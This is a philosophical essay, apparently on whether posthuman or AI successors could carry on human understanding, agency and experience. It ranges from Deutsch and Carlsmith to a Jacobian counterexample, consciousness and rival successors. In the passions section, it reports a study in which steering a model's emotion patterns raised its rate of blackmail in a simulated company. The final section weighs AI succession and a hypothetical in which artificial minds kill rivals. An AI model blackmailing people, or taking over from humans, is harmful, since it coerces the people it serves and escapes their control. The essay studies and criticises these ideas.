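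McGinn's position answers Deutsch's charge about the supernatural. An explanation can be beyond one kind of mind without being beyond every kind, just as radio waves were natural long before anyone could detect them. The myth of Persephone is a bad explanation because nothing supports it and almost any other story would have done as well. Neither objection applies to the modest claim that there is a good explanation we will never grasp.

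The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks such limits are likely. His Confluence essay *Black holes are simpler than forests and science has its limits* points out that human brains have hardly changed since our ancestors lived on the savannah, so it is remarkable that they can cope with quantum theory at all. He suggests that there may be concepts essential to physics that we are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism. Perhaps the geometry of space and time at the smallest scales is too hard for us, and some insights will have to wait for a posthuman intelligence. In *What are the limits of human understanding*, Rees wonders whether any universe complicated enough to produce us must be too complicated for us to understand.

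Rees calls his view a hunch. The comparison with monkeys does not strengthen it much, because monkeys have no language in which to define new concepts, and Wolfendale may be right that language lets people go well beyond the problems their brains evolved to solve. Nagel's example is better because his permanent nine-year-olds can talk. But it is hard to know what would hold them back forever if they had unlimited time, paper and teachers. Deutsch could say they lack only memory or interest, while Nagel could say they lack something deeper.

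Examples cannot settle whether anything is beyond human understanding. As one reader in the online discussion of Deutsch remarks, if there is something humans can't think of, then no human can think of it, and all we will notice is our own confusion. For the same reason, Deutsch cannot confirm that we are universal explainers. Physicists' past successes show that human understanding has gone surprisingly far, but they necessarily include only what humans were able to understand.

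### From computing to understanding

Rees accepts that any process is computable in principle, but he denies that being able to compute something is the same as having insight into it. His example is the Mandelbrot set. To test whether a number belongs to the set, we start from zero, then repeatedly square the result and add the number. The number belongs if the results never grow without limit. A clerk could apply this rule without any idea of the intricate shape a computer draws with it. Rees says nobody who had only the rule could picture the shape the way we picture a circle.

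This is a good example of computing without insight, though being unable to picture something is not quite the same as failing to understand it. Mathematicians have proved a great deal about the Mandelbrot set, including that it is all in one piece, and they know why. Their understanding came from new ideas about the set, which nobody could have obtained just by running the rule for longer.

Several readers in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* make related objections. One cites John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who understands no Chinese gives fluent replies by following written instructions for manipulating the characters. The same reader says he could have taught his kindergarten self to carry out the steps of Boolean logic, but the child would not have known why he was doing them or been able to work out a rule he had forgotten.

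Deutsch treats computing and explaining as separate abilities, and guesses that humans acquired the ability to explain anything in a single jump. The fact that our brains can run any program therefore doesn't prove his conclusion by itself, because he also needs that guess.

Pencil and paper helped Einstein because he could take what he had written back into his head and go on thinking with it. But a posthuman explanation might have a million parts, each of which makes sense only in light of all the others. A human with enough paper could check any part but never see how they fit together. Bostrom makes a similar point about chimpanzees and us. Even if posthumans were computable and finite sentences of our own languages could express all their concepts, whole levels of understanding could still be closed to us, since a finite sentence can take a thousand years to read.

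An explanation that is computable in principle is understandable by us only if it can be divided into pieces small enough for humans to take in, or if humans change so that they can take in larger ones. The second possibility doesn't trouble Deutsch, who thinks of extra memory as an improved pencil. But only the first would let humans as they are now share in their successors' understanding.

### What an insect gets right about people

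People who doubt that we could follow posthumans often say that posthumans would be to us as we are to insects. Hal Finney (1998), in *Singularity*, a post to an email list of futurists, examined this analogy more carefully than most. Insects probably understand nothing, so we can infer little from their failure to understand us about a creature that does understand things. Finney therefore recast the analogy in terms of something insects do have, a working model of their surroundings. A butterfly can find flowers and avoid predators, even if it does so as unthinkingly as a robot.

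Finney argued that this model handles humans rather well by its own standards. Butterflies treat people as large animals to avoid, which is a sound policy because some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off us very successfully. Finney concluded that humans could similarly expect to predict some of what posthumans do, at the level of detail that matters to us, while missing nearly all of their mental life. He suggested that Robin Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might provide such predictions.

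The argument corrects an exaggeration, but Finney chose species that have done well. Dodos also had a working model of their surroundings, in which large animals were nothing to fear, and it failed as soon as sailors arrived. Insects evolved their good models over many generations, through a vast number of deaths. Humans facing their first posthumans would have to get things right faster, by thinking. In *Re*, a reply on the same list, Gerhard Kessell-Haak (1998) preferred to compare us with chimpanzees, which have fairly complex societies and a simple sense of self. A laboratory chimpanzee may learn a good deal about the habits and moods of the people who work there.

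Finney's conclusion is about getting along with posthumans, and it might matter a great deal to our safety. But getting along with them would not give us a share in their understanding, just as a chimpanzee that could predict every researcher's movements would have no share in the research.

### Trusting minds that have thought for longer

Unlike fleas and chimpanzees, we could ask our successors questions. Carlsmith considers how we should regard their answers. He imagines that people scan human brains and gradually enlarge the resulting digital minds until each fills a fifty-storey building with computers. Perhaps ten million of these minds then spend a thousand years trying to understand the world through art, literature and philosophy as well as science. Nearly everyone would agree that these minds know better than we do, but Carlsmith thinks this could mean two things.

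In what Carlsmith calls concrete deference, we keep our own questions and trust posthuman minds to answer them. They would know which drugs cure which cancers, how babies learn and perhaps which theory of consciousness is true. In sublime deference, we would defer to thoughts we cannot have, about topics we cannot conceive of. Here he compares the gap between them and us to the gap between Einstein and a mouse.

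Concrete deference gives us knowledge by testimony. If the minds told us that a certain drug cures leukaemia, we could believe them, give the drug to patients and see that it works. Sublime deference does not give us even that, because we can't learn something from a speaker without understanding the sentence. A person with no concept of an electron who hears somebody say that electrons have spin can know only that the speaker said something true.

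Our questions could also turn out to be bad ones. Carlsmith observes that people in 1500 might have expected us to have perfected exorcism by now, and that Aristotle might have hoped for a finished theory of the vegetative soul. We can tell roughly what they had in mind, but we no longer think in those terms. We do still use the concept of a rock, and have added electrons to our account of it. Carlsmith expects future minds to discard some of our concepts and build on others. He warns against assuming that they will overturn everything, because many of our concepts are good ones, but he suspects that many philosophical questions will disappear rather than be answered.

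People whose question is later discarded may still be able to understand why. Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know the properties of the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled. Later physicists concluded that no such medium was needed. If we could bring one of the earlier physicists back, we could teach him relativity in a year or two, and he would probably feel that he had learned what he wanted to know. He could follow the reasoning that led from his question to the one that replaced it, much as Aristotle might come to accept the argument against slavery. The loss is more serious if our successors cannot teach us why we were asking the wrong question and can only assure us that we were.

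### Science that outruns its users

Scientists already depend on work that none of them can follow in full. Paul Humphreys (2009) argues in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* that computational science uses methods that "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". He calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know every element of it relevant to trusting its result, and essentially opaque if that person's nature prevents her from knowing them all. Most computer simulations are essentially opaque to us because they involve too many steps, carried out too fast, for any person or group to examine.

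Humphreys distinguishes a hybrid scenario, in which people and machines do science together, from an automated scenario, in which machines do all of it. In the hybrid scenario, scientists have to design their models and displays to suit human minds as well as computers. They also face what he calls the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how humans can understand and evaluate methods that exceed their abilities. *More-than-human science*, an essay on the automated scenario, describes machines carrying on the scientific work that humans started. Nobody would then need to make the results suitable for human minds, though the machines or their owners could choose to.

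Humphreys also objects to arguments about what people could do in principle. He calls it a philosophical fantasy to suppose that a computer might calculate every state of a system instantly, and he notes that a weather model is useless for prediction if it takes a million years to run. The same objection applies to Deutsch's universal explainers, because a human who would need ten thousand years to follow a posthuman proof, without ever losing her place, will not follow it.

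In his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves*, Humphreys compared computers with scientific instruments. Telescopes extend our senses, and computers extend the mathematics we can use. If the comparison is right, posthuman science might extend our understanding in the same way. In a review also titled *Extending Ourselves*, Paul Thagard praises the comparison but thinks Humphreys underestimates how much science aims at explanation as well as prediction. A person can see Saturn's rings for herself through a telescope, but she can receive a correct forecast without understanding why it will rain. If successors gave us only predictions, we would likewise not understand why those predictions were correct.

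Individual humans have arguably never understood much. In the same email discussion as Finney's post, Damien Sullivan remarked that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747. We still say that people understand aeroplanes, because each part has some engineer who understands it. Perhaps humans and posthumans could together understand the universe in the same way. But engineers divide their labour for convenience. The engineer who designs the wings could have studied engines instead, and she can ask her colleagues to explain a decision that looks wrong to her. Humans could not learn the posthumans' work or follow their explanations, though posthumans could do both with human work. Humans who no longer contributed to science could share credit for what posthumans discovered, but they would not understand it.

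The aeroplane engineers also trust one another, and philosophers of science disagree about whether that kind of trust extends to machines. Inkeri Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the view that scientists can trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do. A simulation cannot take that responsibility. On this view, we could trust posthumans as colleagues if they answered for their mistakes, even if we could not follow their reasoning. We probably could not trust Roden's hyperplastic agents in this way, because they have no beliefs and make no promises.

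Ted Chiang's (2000) very short story, written as an editorial in a scientific journal, imagines how human scientists might live with such colleagues. In the story, no one has submitted a report of original research for twenty-five years. "Metahumans", whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth, now make all the discoveries and share them by direct transfer between brains. Human journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant human readers. Some human scientists have given up, and the rest have turned to hermeneutics, interpreting what the metahumans have done.

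Some human scientists decipher metahuman publications, and experiments have confirmed one reading of some decade-old work in genetics. Others take metahuman devices apart to find the physical principles behind them, or watch metahuman laboratories from a distance. One group is studying neutrinos from a huge metahuman collider beneath the Gobi Desert, using a portable metahuman detector that no human can explain. Critics in the story call all this a waste of time, like trying to invent bronze smelting when European steel is available. The editorial replies that hermeneutics increases human knowledge just as original research did, and that humans may notice applications that metahumans overlook. They might even find a way to upgrade existing human brains gradually. It ends by noting that the people who made metahumans possible "were no smarter than we".

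The editorial's case is stronger than its critics allow. A scientist who works out how a metahuman device operates has herself understood something about nature. 4 gravitons' *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on a physics blog, calls Chiang's picture "oddly familiar", and anyone who has spent a month on a cleverer colleague's paper may feel the same. But the humans in the story are always reading work that is years out of date, they cannot tell how much they are missing, and the gap between them and the metahumans grows faster than their understanding.

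### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematicians had some practice at this kind of interpretation in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another by addition and multiplication alone. If such a map can be reversed close to every point, the conjecture held, it can be reversed as a whole. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to show that this is false. The counterexample takes three numbers to three numbers:

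F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how the map stretches space near each point. If it is never zero, the map is reversible near each point. For the counterexample, the determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output alone is not enough to tell which input produced it. Anyone comfortable with fractions can check this in a few minutes. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also confirmed the result with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

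So people quickly knew that the conjecture was false, but understanding why took more work. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, writes that the bare formula looks like a massive miracle. For a typical map of this size, the determinant would contain more than a thousand terms that vary from place to place, and here they all cancel. Tao builds on other people's geometric explanations and tries to remove as many of the miracles as possible.

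It starts from a much more familiar operation, multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to give a cubic. Someone who sees only the product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) cannot tell whether the linear factor was t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3, because three different pairs of factors give the same cubic. But suppose we know that the linear factor was t − 1, and the cubic then changes very slightly. Its roots move only a little, so the new linear factor must be the one whose root is still close to 1. Once an extra condition fixes how the two factors are scaled, multiplication can therefore be reversed near a known pair of factors, but not from the cubic alone.

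That is the main idea of the counterexample, and a good student can follow it. The remaining step is to cut the space of polynomials down to a three-dimensional slice that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao verifies by calculation that one type of slice works, but he admits that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, 2026) tries a different approach, which explains which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formula but not the numbers in front of them.

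*Mathematics and AI* (2026) complains that the counterexample "doesn't really teach us anything". This is fair about the formula alone, but a reader can learn from Tao's account why nearby reversibility is weaker than it looks. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, argues that we ultimately want understanding from mathematics, not just true statements. By that standard, the formula was useful mainly because it gave people something to digest. Isabel Dahlgren, in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs*, reports a prediction that mathematicians will stop regarding an undigested proof as a solution, just as people do not regard raw ingredients as a meal.

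The example shows that humans can come to understand a result that originated outside human thinking, sometimes within days. It also shows that a nonhuman can help them do so, since Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Posthumans who cared to explain themselves might be excellent teachers, and Chiang's metahumans may just have been poor at teaching.

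But this was a favourable case, because the formula fits on three lines and rests on ideas about polynomials that mathematicians already had. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that disproving a claim takes only one counterexample, while a proof has to show that the claim is always true. A proof can be much longer, sometimes unavoidably, because in any fixed system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 that four colours are enough for any map, a computer had to check nearly two thousand cases, and for decades nobody found a proof that a person could work through by hand.

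People could look for better concepts to shorten such a proof, as they have often done before, and an argument that fills a library today may fit on a page in a century. But this may not always work. A posthuman mathematician with a large enough memory might see the point of a million-page proof as easily as we see that a cubic has three linear factors. She could assure us that the theorem was true and explain any page we asked about. We would then know that the theorem was true and understand each page as we read it, but we still wouldn't understand why the theorem holds.

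## Successors without conscious experience

A posthuman mathematician who understands a million-page proof might enjoy seeing the argument come together, as human mathematicians do, or she might never feel anything at all. Philosophers say that a being has phenomenal consciousness if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that being. Posthumans without phenomenal consciousness might still write proofs, keep promises and cry at funerals. We might never notice the difference, but many people would say that there was nobody there to continue human agency or understanding.

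### Robots that learn by imitation

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that artificial successors could be worth creating even if they lacked phenomenal consciousness. They hold that humans collectively have intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings. They borrow philosopher Guy Kahane's idea that a thing's importance depends on how much it contributes to the total value around it. If nothing beyond the Earth has value, life here accounts for all the value in the universe, and humans probably account for most of it. So if we foresaw our extinction and could not prevent it, we would have a strong reason to save whatever part of that value we could.

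The threat would have to develop slowly, like irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses, to leave time for preparation. Lavazza and Vilaça, unlike Shiller, regard replacement as a last resort.

Their model comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. The mother of a seriously ill girl, Josie, wants the robot Klara to learn Josie's behaviour and attitudes well enough to replace her if she dies. In the same way, humanoid robots could study particular people and acquire their posture, voice, knowledge, tastes and affections. They would receive memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, so nobody would have to upload a brain. Other robots would combine average human psychology with selected traits instead of copying a particular person.

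Billions of such robots would be too many to build, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy and what to leave out. Lavazza and Vilaça want successors that are rational, averse to harming others and free of our antisocial tendencies, though they doubt that a population of kind and submissive Klaras would be ideal. People with different religions and interests would probably never agree on the right mixture, so they suggest letting a machine-learning algorithm choose it, perhaps after a democratic vote to use one.

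An algorithm might predict which mixtures of traits would produce a stable society, but someone would still have to choose its goal. Lavazza and Vilaça recognise that data and designers can be biased. But even with perfect data, two honest designers would get different successors if one prized equality and the other individual excellence.

Lavazza and Vilaça think the robots would probably not be conscious as we are, though they leave the possibility open. They believe the Earth would keep part of its value. The robots could advance knowledge, perhaps more efficiently than we do, and could act morally, as Klara does when, for Josie's sake, she sacrifices a component she needs. They might also restart life from chemicals, or speed up evolution until conscious beings appeared again.

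One of their suggestions fits badly with the rest. They write that if sentient beings have the most value, we should favour copying people with the richest experience, such as artists or those who have been through a great deal. But if the robots feel nothing, copying such a person would preserve what she said about her experiences and how they changed her behaviour, and not the experiences themselves.

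### Erler's sleepwalkers

Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, asks how valuable a world of such robots would be. He first argues that psychological continuity does not require an unbroken stream of consciousness, which humans don't have anyway. If memories and desires are defined only by what they do, a robot that feels nothing could have both, and Relation R could hold between one of us and the robot. If psychological continuity is also what makes someone the same person, we could survive human extinction as "AI zombies". This might even be good for us, if knowledge, virtue and friendship are good apart from how they feel.

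Erler finds some of these assumptions unpersuasive. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of what we were doing, even if we became extraordinarily good at chess or finished a novel that nobody would consciously read. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. He doubts such a world would have much value, and he thinks we would have much stronger reasons to create successors if we could assume they were conscious.

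The sleepwalker example is a good test of what we want for ourselves, since a person offered years of sleepwalking would have nothing to look forward to. It is less decisive about successors, because people often want things to happen that they will not experience. A dying novelist may hope that a friend will finish her book. But she presumably also hopes that someone will read it, and in the sleepwalker example nobody will, which accounts for much of its force.

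In their reply, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, Lavazza and Vilaça accept that a perfect zombie would not preserve human beings' value. They say the successors they propose could still have a value "oriented towards" preserving human heritage and creating new forms of life that can become conscious. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, a reply to Walter Glannon, they add that the robots would be "active witnesses" to what humans had done.

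This makes the robots more like executors than heirs, since an executor looks after an estate for whoever will inherit it. If the robots never produced conscious life, it is hard to see for whom they would be keeping our heritage. They also would not need to resemble us to restart life, since an automated laboratory with nobody's memories might do it equally well.

### Memory

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences. A robot that had learned by watching Josie might behave as she does while its inner workings were nothing like hers, just as an actor can limp without an injured leg. So even someone who thinks mental states are purely a matter of function could deny that the robot loved Josie's mother. A fairer question is about successors that have the right inner workings and lack only the experiences.

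A memory of an event includes information about what happened, where and when, and remembering usually also involves reliving the event as part of one's own past. *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity* (Klein and Nichols, 2012) describes R.B., a 43-year-old engineer who was hit by a car while cycling. Afterwards, he could recall particular scenes from his life, and he knew when and where they had happened and that they concerned him, but they did not feel like his. Klein and Nichols conclude that one component of the mind supplies a memory's content and another supplies the sense that the memory is one's own.

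This supports Parfit's view, since it suggests that a quasi-memory need not include the conviction that I was there. It gives less support to the idea of memory without conscious experience, because R.B. was conscious throughout and lacked only one feeling. The psychologist Endel Tulving thought that remembering an event required awareness of oneself in time. *Beyond the episodic–semantic continuum* quotes him as saying that one "cannot remember without awareness". *Memory and Consciousness* takes the opposite view, that people can use memories of events without consciously retrieving them.

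Both sides can agree that a successor without experience could keep the information. It could know that its original got married in the rain, and so avoid outdoor weddings. We know where we were born in much the same way, without reliving our births. If Tulving is right, the successor would know its original's life in great detail but would remember nothing.

### Intention

Intentions seem easier to separate from experience. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being with no experiences could act intentionally. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and packs her passport accordingly, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything to her. Thea may want a marker for writing on a whiteboard but feel no craving for it. An intention is largely a plan that guides what someone does next, and a plan need not feel like anything either.

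These examples show that a conscious person can have states she does not feel, but not that a being that never feels anything could have the same states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, some philosophers hold that experiences constitute some of our thoughts and that the rest depend on those thoughts in some way. On such a view, Kaitlyn's unfelt belief might be about Switzerland only because of its links to things she has consciously seen, heard or thought.

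*Machine Intentions* sets out a different objection from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, who argued that machines cannot be agents because forming intentions requires a first-person perspective, which they lack. But a robot that plans to recharge itself before its battery runs out has to distinguish itself from other robots. Baker needs to explain what more a first-person perspective involves, and if it involves experience, her argument assumes what Semler denies.

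Semler seems to have the better case about plans. If masons who felt nothing finished a dead architect's cathedral, adjusting his design when the ground turned out to be soft, his plan would still seem to have played a part. Semler also argues that unconscious beings could respond to moral reasons. If she is right, Korsgaard and Brandom could count unconscious successors as continuing our agency, as long as those successors took up our commitments and corrected them.

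### Passions

Language models provide some evidence about passions without feeling. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and found a pattern of internal activity for each one. The patterns also responded to situations. When the researchers changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol, from safe to dangerous, the activity changed too. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that when the same researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern and suppressed the "calm" one, the model's rate of blackmail in a simulated company rose from 22 to 72 per cent. The opposite change reduced it to zero.

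Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions. Goldenberg and Gross think the name is premature, although they do not consider conscious feeling necessary for emotion. Human fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts until the danger has passed, and they find no such reorganisation in the model, which processes each step in the same fixed way. Sofroniew and colleagues likewise found no persistent emotional state, though they note that the model can access earlier emotional activity in a conversation. Goldenberg and Gross would accept emotions in a system made of any material if it met their functional conditions, and a posthuman mind might well meet them.

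Suppose our successors have functional grief. After a friend's death, they lose interest in other company, keep returning to their old meeting places, and refuse an equally charming replacement. They would satisfy the earlier test for love as a motive, but they would feel no pain at the loss.

Without conscious experience, some passions would lose their point as well as their feel. We value compassion largely because other people suffer, and a nurse who felt nothing could still relieve a patient's pain. But if no one in a population felt anything, there would be no pain to relieve. Its members might still rush to help when they heard screams, even though nobody had ever been in agony. Curiosity could keep its point, because questions about distant galaxies do not depend on anyone's feelings. Unconscious successors could therefore keep some of our passions in a recognisable form, but others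 would survive only as habits that no longer helped anyone.

### Understanding

In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) argues that to grasp a proposition at a given moment is to have an experience with that proposition as its content. He rejects the view that understanding is an ability, which the mechanic who can predict what will happen if she changes an engine part seems to support. In one of his examples, Jane has smoked for over fifteen years and knows all about the risks, but she quits only when a colleague develops lung cancer. Bourget thinks she has learned nothing new about smoking but now grasps what she already believed.

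Bourget denies that the ability to draw inferences could explain grasping. Anyone can draw conclusions from the Sun's volume, such as that it is larger than a house, yet hardly anyone grasps how big it is. Someone who has never seen colours could learn enough to draw more inferences about them than most sighted people can, but still would not grasp what red is. If Bourget is right, successors without experience would grasp nothing, including their own finished science.

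Hu, in *Grasping a proposition*, replies with a variation on the story of Mary, a scientist who knows everything about colour vision but has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. In Hu's version, Mary has a child who lives in the same room. Both believe that ripe tomatoes are red, but only Mary can say whether a tomato without lycopene would still look red to people outside. Mary seems to grasp the proposition better, though neither has ever seen red. Hu concludes that grasping a proposition means processing it in a way that lets one reason about what would follow if things were different. Otherwise, he argues, nobody could grasp Fermat's Last Theorem, and Heisenberg would not have had a good grasp of quantum mechanics.

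Bourget can answer part of this, because he thinks abstract thought has its own kind of experience, which need not involve pictures. But Hu's account fits scientific understanding better. We judge whether a student understands tides by asking her what would happen if the Moon were farther away, and what she feels as she answers doesn't affect our judgment.

Experience itself is an exception. The people of the year 3000 in the opening example know how matter gives rise to experience. Unconscious successors might develop a theory of this that let them answer every question about what would happen if a brain were different. But they would not know what any feeling is like, just as Mary does not know what seeing color is like before she leaves her room, and unlike her they could never find out. If we want our successors to fully understand nature, and that includes knowing what pain is like,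 they would have to be able to feel it.

### What consciousness may depend on

On functionalist theories, a successor with the right organisation would be conscious whatever it was made of. Lavazza and Vilaça discuss computationalism, on which an exact computational copy of a conscious being would also be conscious, but they consider such copies a distant prospect. The opposing view is that consciousness needs a biological basis. John Searle, its best-known defender, argued that simulating a brain no more produces consciousness than simulating a storm makes anyone wet. Sauchelli's doubt about digital systems fits this view. *Desire homuncularism*, a discussion of Daniel Dennett's late work, suggests an intermediate position, on which minds may need the kind of caring found throughout living things, down to their smallest parts, but something non-biological could in principle be organised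 in that way.

Which of these views is right remains an open question. Sofroniew and colleagues measured and altered emotional patterns inside a machine, but stress that their findings do not imply that it has any subjective experience.

Enhanced biological descendants would be conscious on either view, as long as they kept living brains. If they gradually replaced their neurons with chips, functionalists would expect their experience to stay the same as long as the brain's organisation did. On the biological view, their experience would disappear at some stage, though they might still say they felt fine.

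On functionalist theories, uploads would be conscious if the copying preserved the right organisation. Artificial minds formed from human culture would also need that organisation, and learning to talk as we do would not guarantee it. On the biological view, both would lack experience however well they functioned. They might still carry out our plans and extend most of our science, but they would not grieve or feel pain. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest avoiding this problem by building hybrid successors that combine electronics with brain organoids, small models of the brain that scientists grow from human cells.

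The strangers from the distant planet are presumably living organisms, so they could be conscious whether or not consciousness needs a biological basis. If it does, they might be moved by the music they found in our ruins, while an upload of our mother would play it perfectly without consciously hearing it.

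## Takeover, rival successors and who decides which one counts

Suppose the upload of our mother is conscious after all, and technicians have started a second copy in another city from the same scan. Both remember our childhood and expect to live in her house. Humanity could face a similar problem on a larger scale. By the year 3000 there might be enhanced descendants on Earth, uploads in orbit and artificial minds around other stars, each group considering itself the main line. How a group came to succeed humans might also matter, since one that killed them could have the same values and abilities as one that waited for them to die out.

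### The closest continuer

In 1981 the American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a rule for deciding between rival claimants. *Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) explains that, under this rule, the original survives only if something that exists later continues it closely enough. If a ship burns to ash and a shoal of fish happens to follow its planned route, nobody thinks the fish are the ship. When there are several close enough continuers, the closest one is the original, unless two tie for closest, in which case neither is.

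It matters who decides which successor counts, because the answer can depend on what they care about. In a case Thomas Hobbes imagined, sailors replace a ship's planks one by one, and somebody collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. The repaired ship has the better claim to be the original if we care about an unbroken path through space and time, but the rebuilt one does if we care about the original wood. Nozick deliberately left open how to measure closeness, because different things matter for ships, mountains and people.

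We can apply Nozick's rule to two populations using invented scores. Suppose enhanced descendants who have forgotten most of our culture score 9 out of 10 for biological descent and 3 for culture, while artificial minds formed from human culture score 0 and 10. If descent and culture count equally, the descendants average 6 and the artificial minds 5, so the descendants are humanity's closest continuer. If culture counts twice as much as descent, the descendants average 5 and the artificial minds about 6.7, so the artificial minds are the closest continuer. If culture counts nine-sevenths as much as descent, the two groups tie, and under the rule neither is humanity.

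Nozick thought that the weight each person gives to different kinds of continuity helps to determine who she is, so two people could give different answers about the same case and both be right. This is harder to apply to a population, because its members would disagree about the weights, with some caring most about grandchildren and others about libraries.

Nozick's theory makes a person's survival depend on what happens to somebody else, as does the rule against branching that Olson found arbitrary. *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival* raises the same objection. In *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, Slors (2004) replies that the theory is a genuine account of what persons are, on which their identity depends partly on things outside them. He thinks it addresses a problem that theories restricted to what is inside a person cannot solve.

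This dependence on rivals has an ugly consequence when the rivals are populations. With equal weights, the artificial minds in the example come second, but they would become the closest continuer if they killed all the enhanced descendants. Defenders could reasonably reply that the rule determines only who continues humanity, not who deserves to, but then we can't use it to decide whom to give the Earth to.

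Nozick held that we should care especially about our closest continuer, but also about the others in proportion to their closeness. This brings him nearer to Parfit, who thought that if surgeons divided a man's brain, the man would have what matters in survival twice over.

Ordinary people seem even more willing to accept two equal successors. Woike and colleagues asked 1,525 participants about imaginary accidents that split one person into two, and had them divide compensation money or settle an inheritance. Most relied on memory, personality and other psychological features, and gave some weight to the body and social relationships. Many said that both resulting people were the original. This cannot be right as a claim about numerical identity, since the two are not the same person as each other. But the participants may have meant something looser, such as that both people carry on the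 original's life, which is possible for two successors. Similarly, several churches can continue the early Christian church without being one church.

### What structure cannot settle

Ilya Shkrob's *A Structural Framework for Succession*, from November 2026, treats ties mathematically. It models a lineage as a set of states joined by changes, such as retraining or copying. For a given characteristic, such as honesty, a legal duty or a biological feature, the model records which later items are compatible descendants of which earlier ones. The characteristic may therefore have no descendants, one or several after each change.

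A characteristic is dead along a path if it has no descendants at some stage. It is preserved if it has exactly one at every stage. It is diluted if it has at least one at every stage and more than one at some stage. For example, a council of uploads might have a duty to look after the last human settlement. The table counts the descendants of that duty along four possible paths.

| Path | At the start | After the first change | After the second change | Status |
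|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to new hardware, then repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | Preserved |
| Move to new hardware, then erase the duty | 1 | 1 | 0 | Dead |
| Move to new hardware, then copy the council | 1 | 1 | 2 | Diluted |
| Copy the council, then delete one copy | 1 | 2 | 1 | Diluted |

On the last path, only one council remains, but the duty still counts as diluted because for a while there was no unique successor. A diluted duty is not necessarily weaker, since both copies might take it as seriously as the original council did.

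Call the two copies on the third path North and South, and suppose they are exactly alike and have matching futures in the model. If we swap them throughout the model, every relation in it stays the same. So a rule that uses only those relations must treat both copies the same way. It can recognise both, recognise neither or leave both undecided, but it cannot choose North over South.

Shkrob illustrates this with algebra. The polynomial x² + 1 has no simpler factors over the real numbers, but over the complex numbers it splits into (x − i)(x + i). Swapping i with −i leaves the relations between the polynomials and their factors unchanged, so mathematicians could not use those relations to identify "the" square root of −1 and had to call one of the two numbers i.

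The result is a problem only if exactly one successor may inherit. North and South could share the duty, and Shkrob treats the demand for a single heir as a further assumption that is not part of the mathematics. If we require a single heir, something outside the original structure has to break the tie. We could describe the copies in more detail, adopt a rule such as preferring the copy named in a launch record, or change which copies are candidates. With more detail, we might find that North started running a thousandth of a second earlier. That would distinguish the copies, but it would not explain why starting first should entitle North to anything.

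Real successors would seldom be mirror images. Enhanced descendants differ from artificial minds in many ways, so a structural rule could choose between them without contradicting the theorem. Somebody would still have to choose the rule, and Shkrob proposes none. The framework also tracks branching but does not classify merging. If human and machine traditions of storytelling fused into one, each would count as preserved, even though nobody could tell them apart. Shkrob only sketches how to represent a successor that combines several predecessors. This is a large gap when the subject is humanity, because most human minds have several predecessors.

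### Acceptance on both sides

One way to choose from outside the structure is simply to accept somebody. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn, told the interviewer Patel that it is "our choice" whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified. He found it odd that people could choose something they feel so strongly about.

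Adoption does work roughly like this, since a couple can make a stranger's baby their daughter by taking her in, whatever her ancestry. But acceptance has limits, as villagers in sixteenth-century France discovered in the case of Martin Guerre, which Woike and colleagues retell. Arnaud du Tilh took Guerre's name and lived for three years with Guerre's wife and children. Then the real Guerre came back from the war, and the court had du Tilh hanged. Living as Guerre had not made du Tilh the same man. Humans could similarly grant artificial minds a place in the human family, but this would not make the machines curious or connect them to our science.

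It is also unclear who would decide whether to accept AIs as successors. Sutton begins his argument that succession is inevitable with the claim that no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view. If he is right, nobody can make that decision for humanity as a whole, and different people will decide differently.

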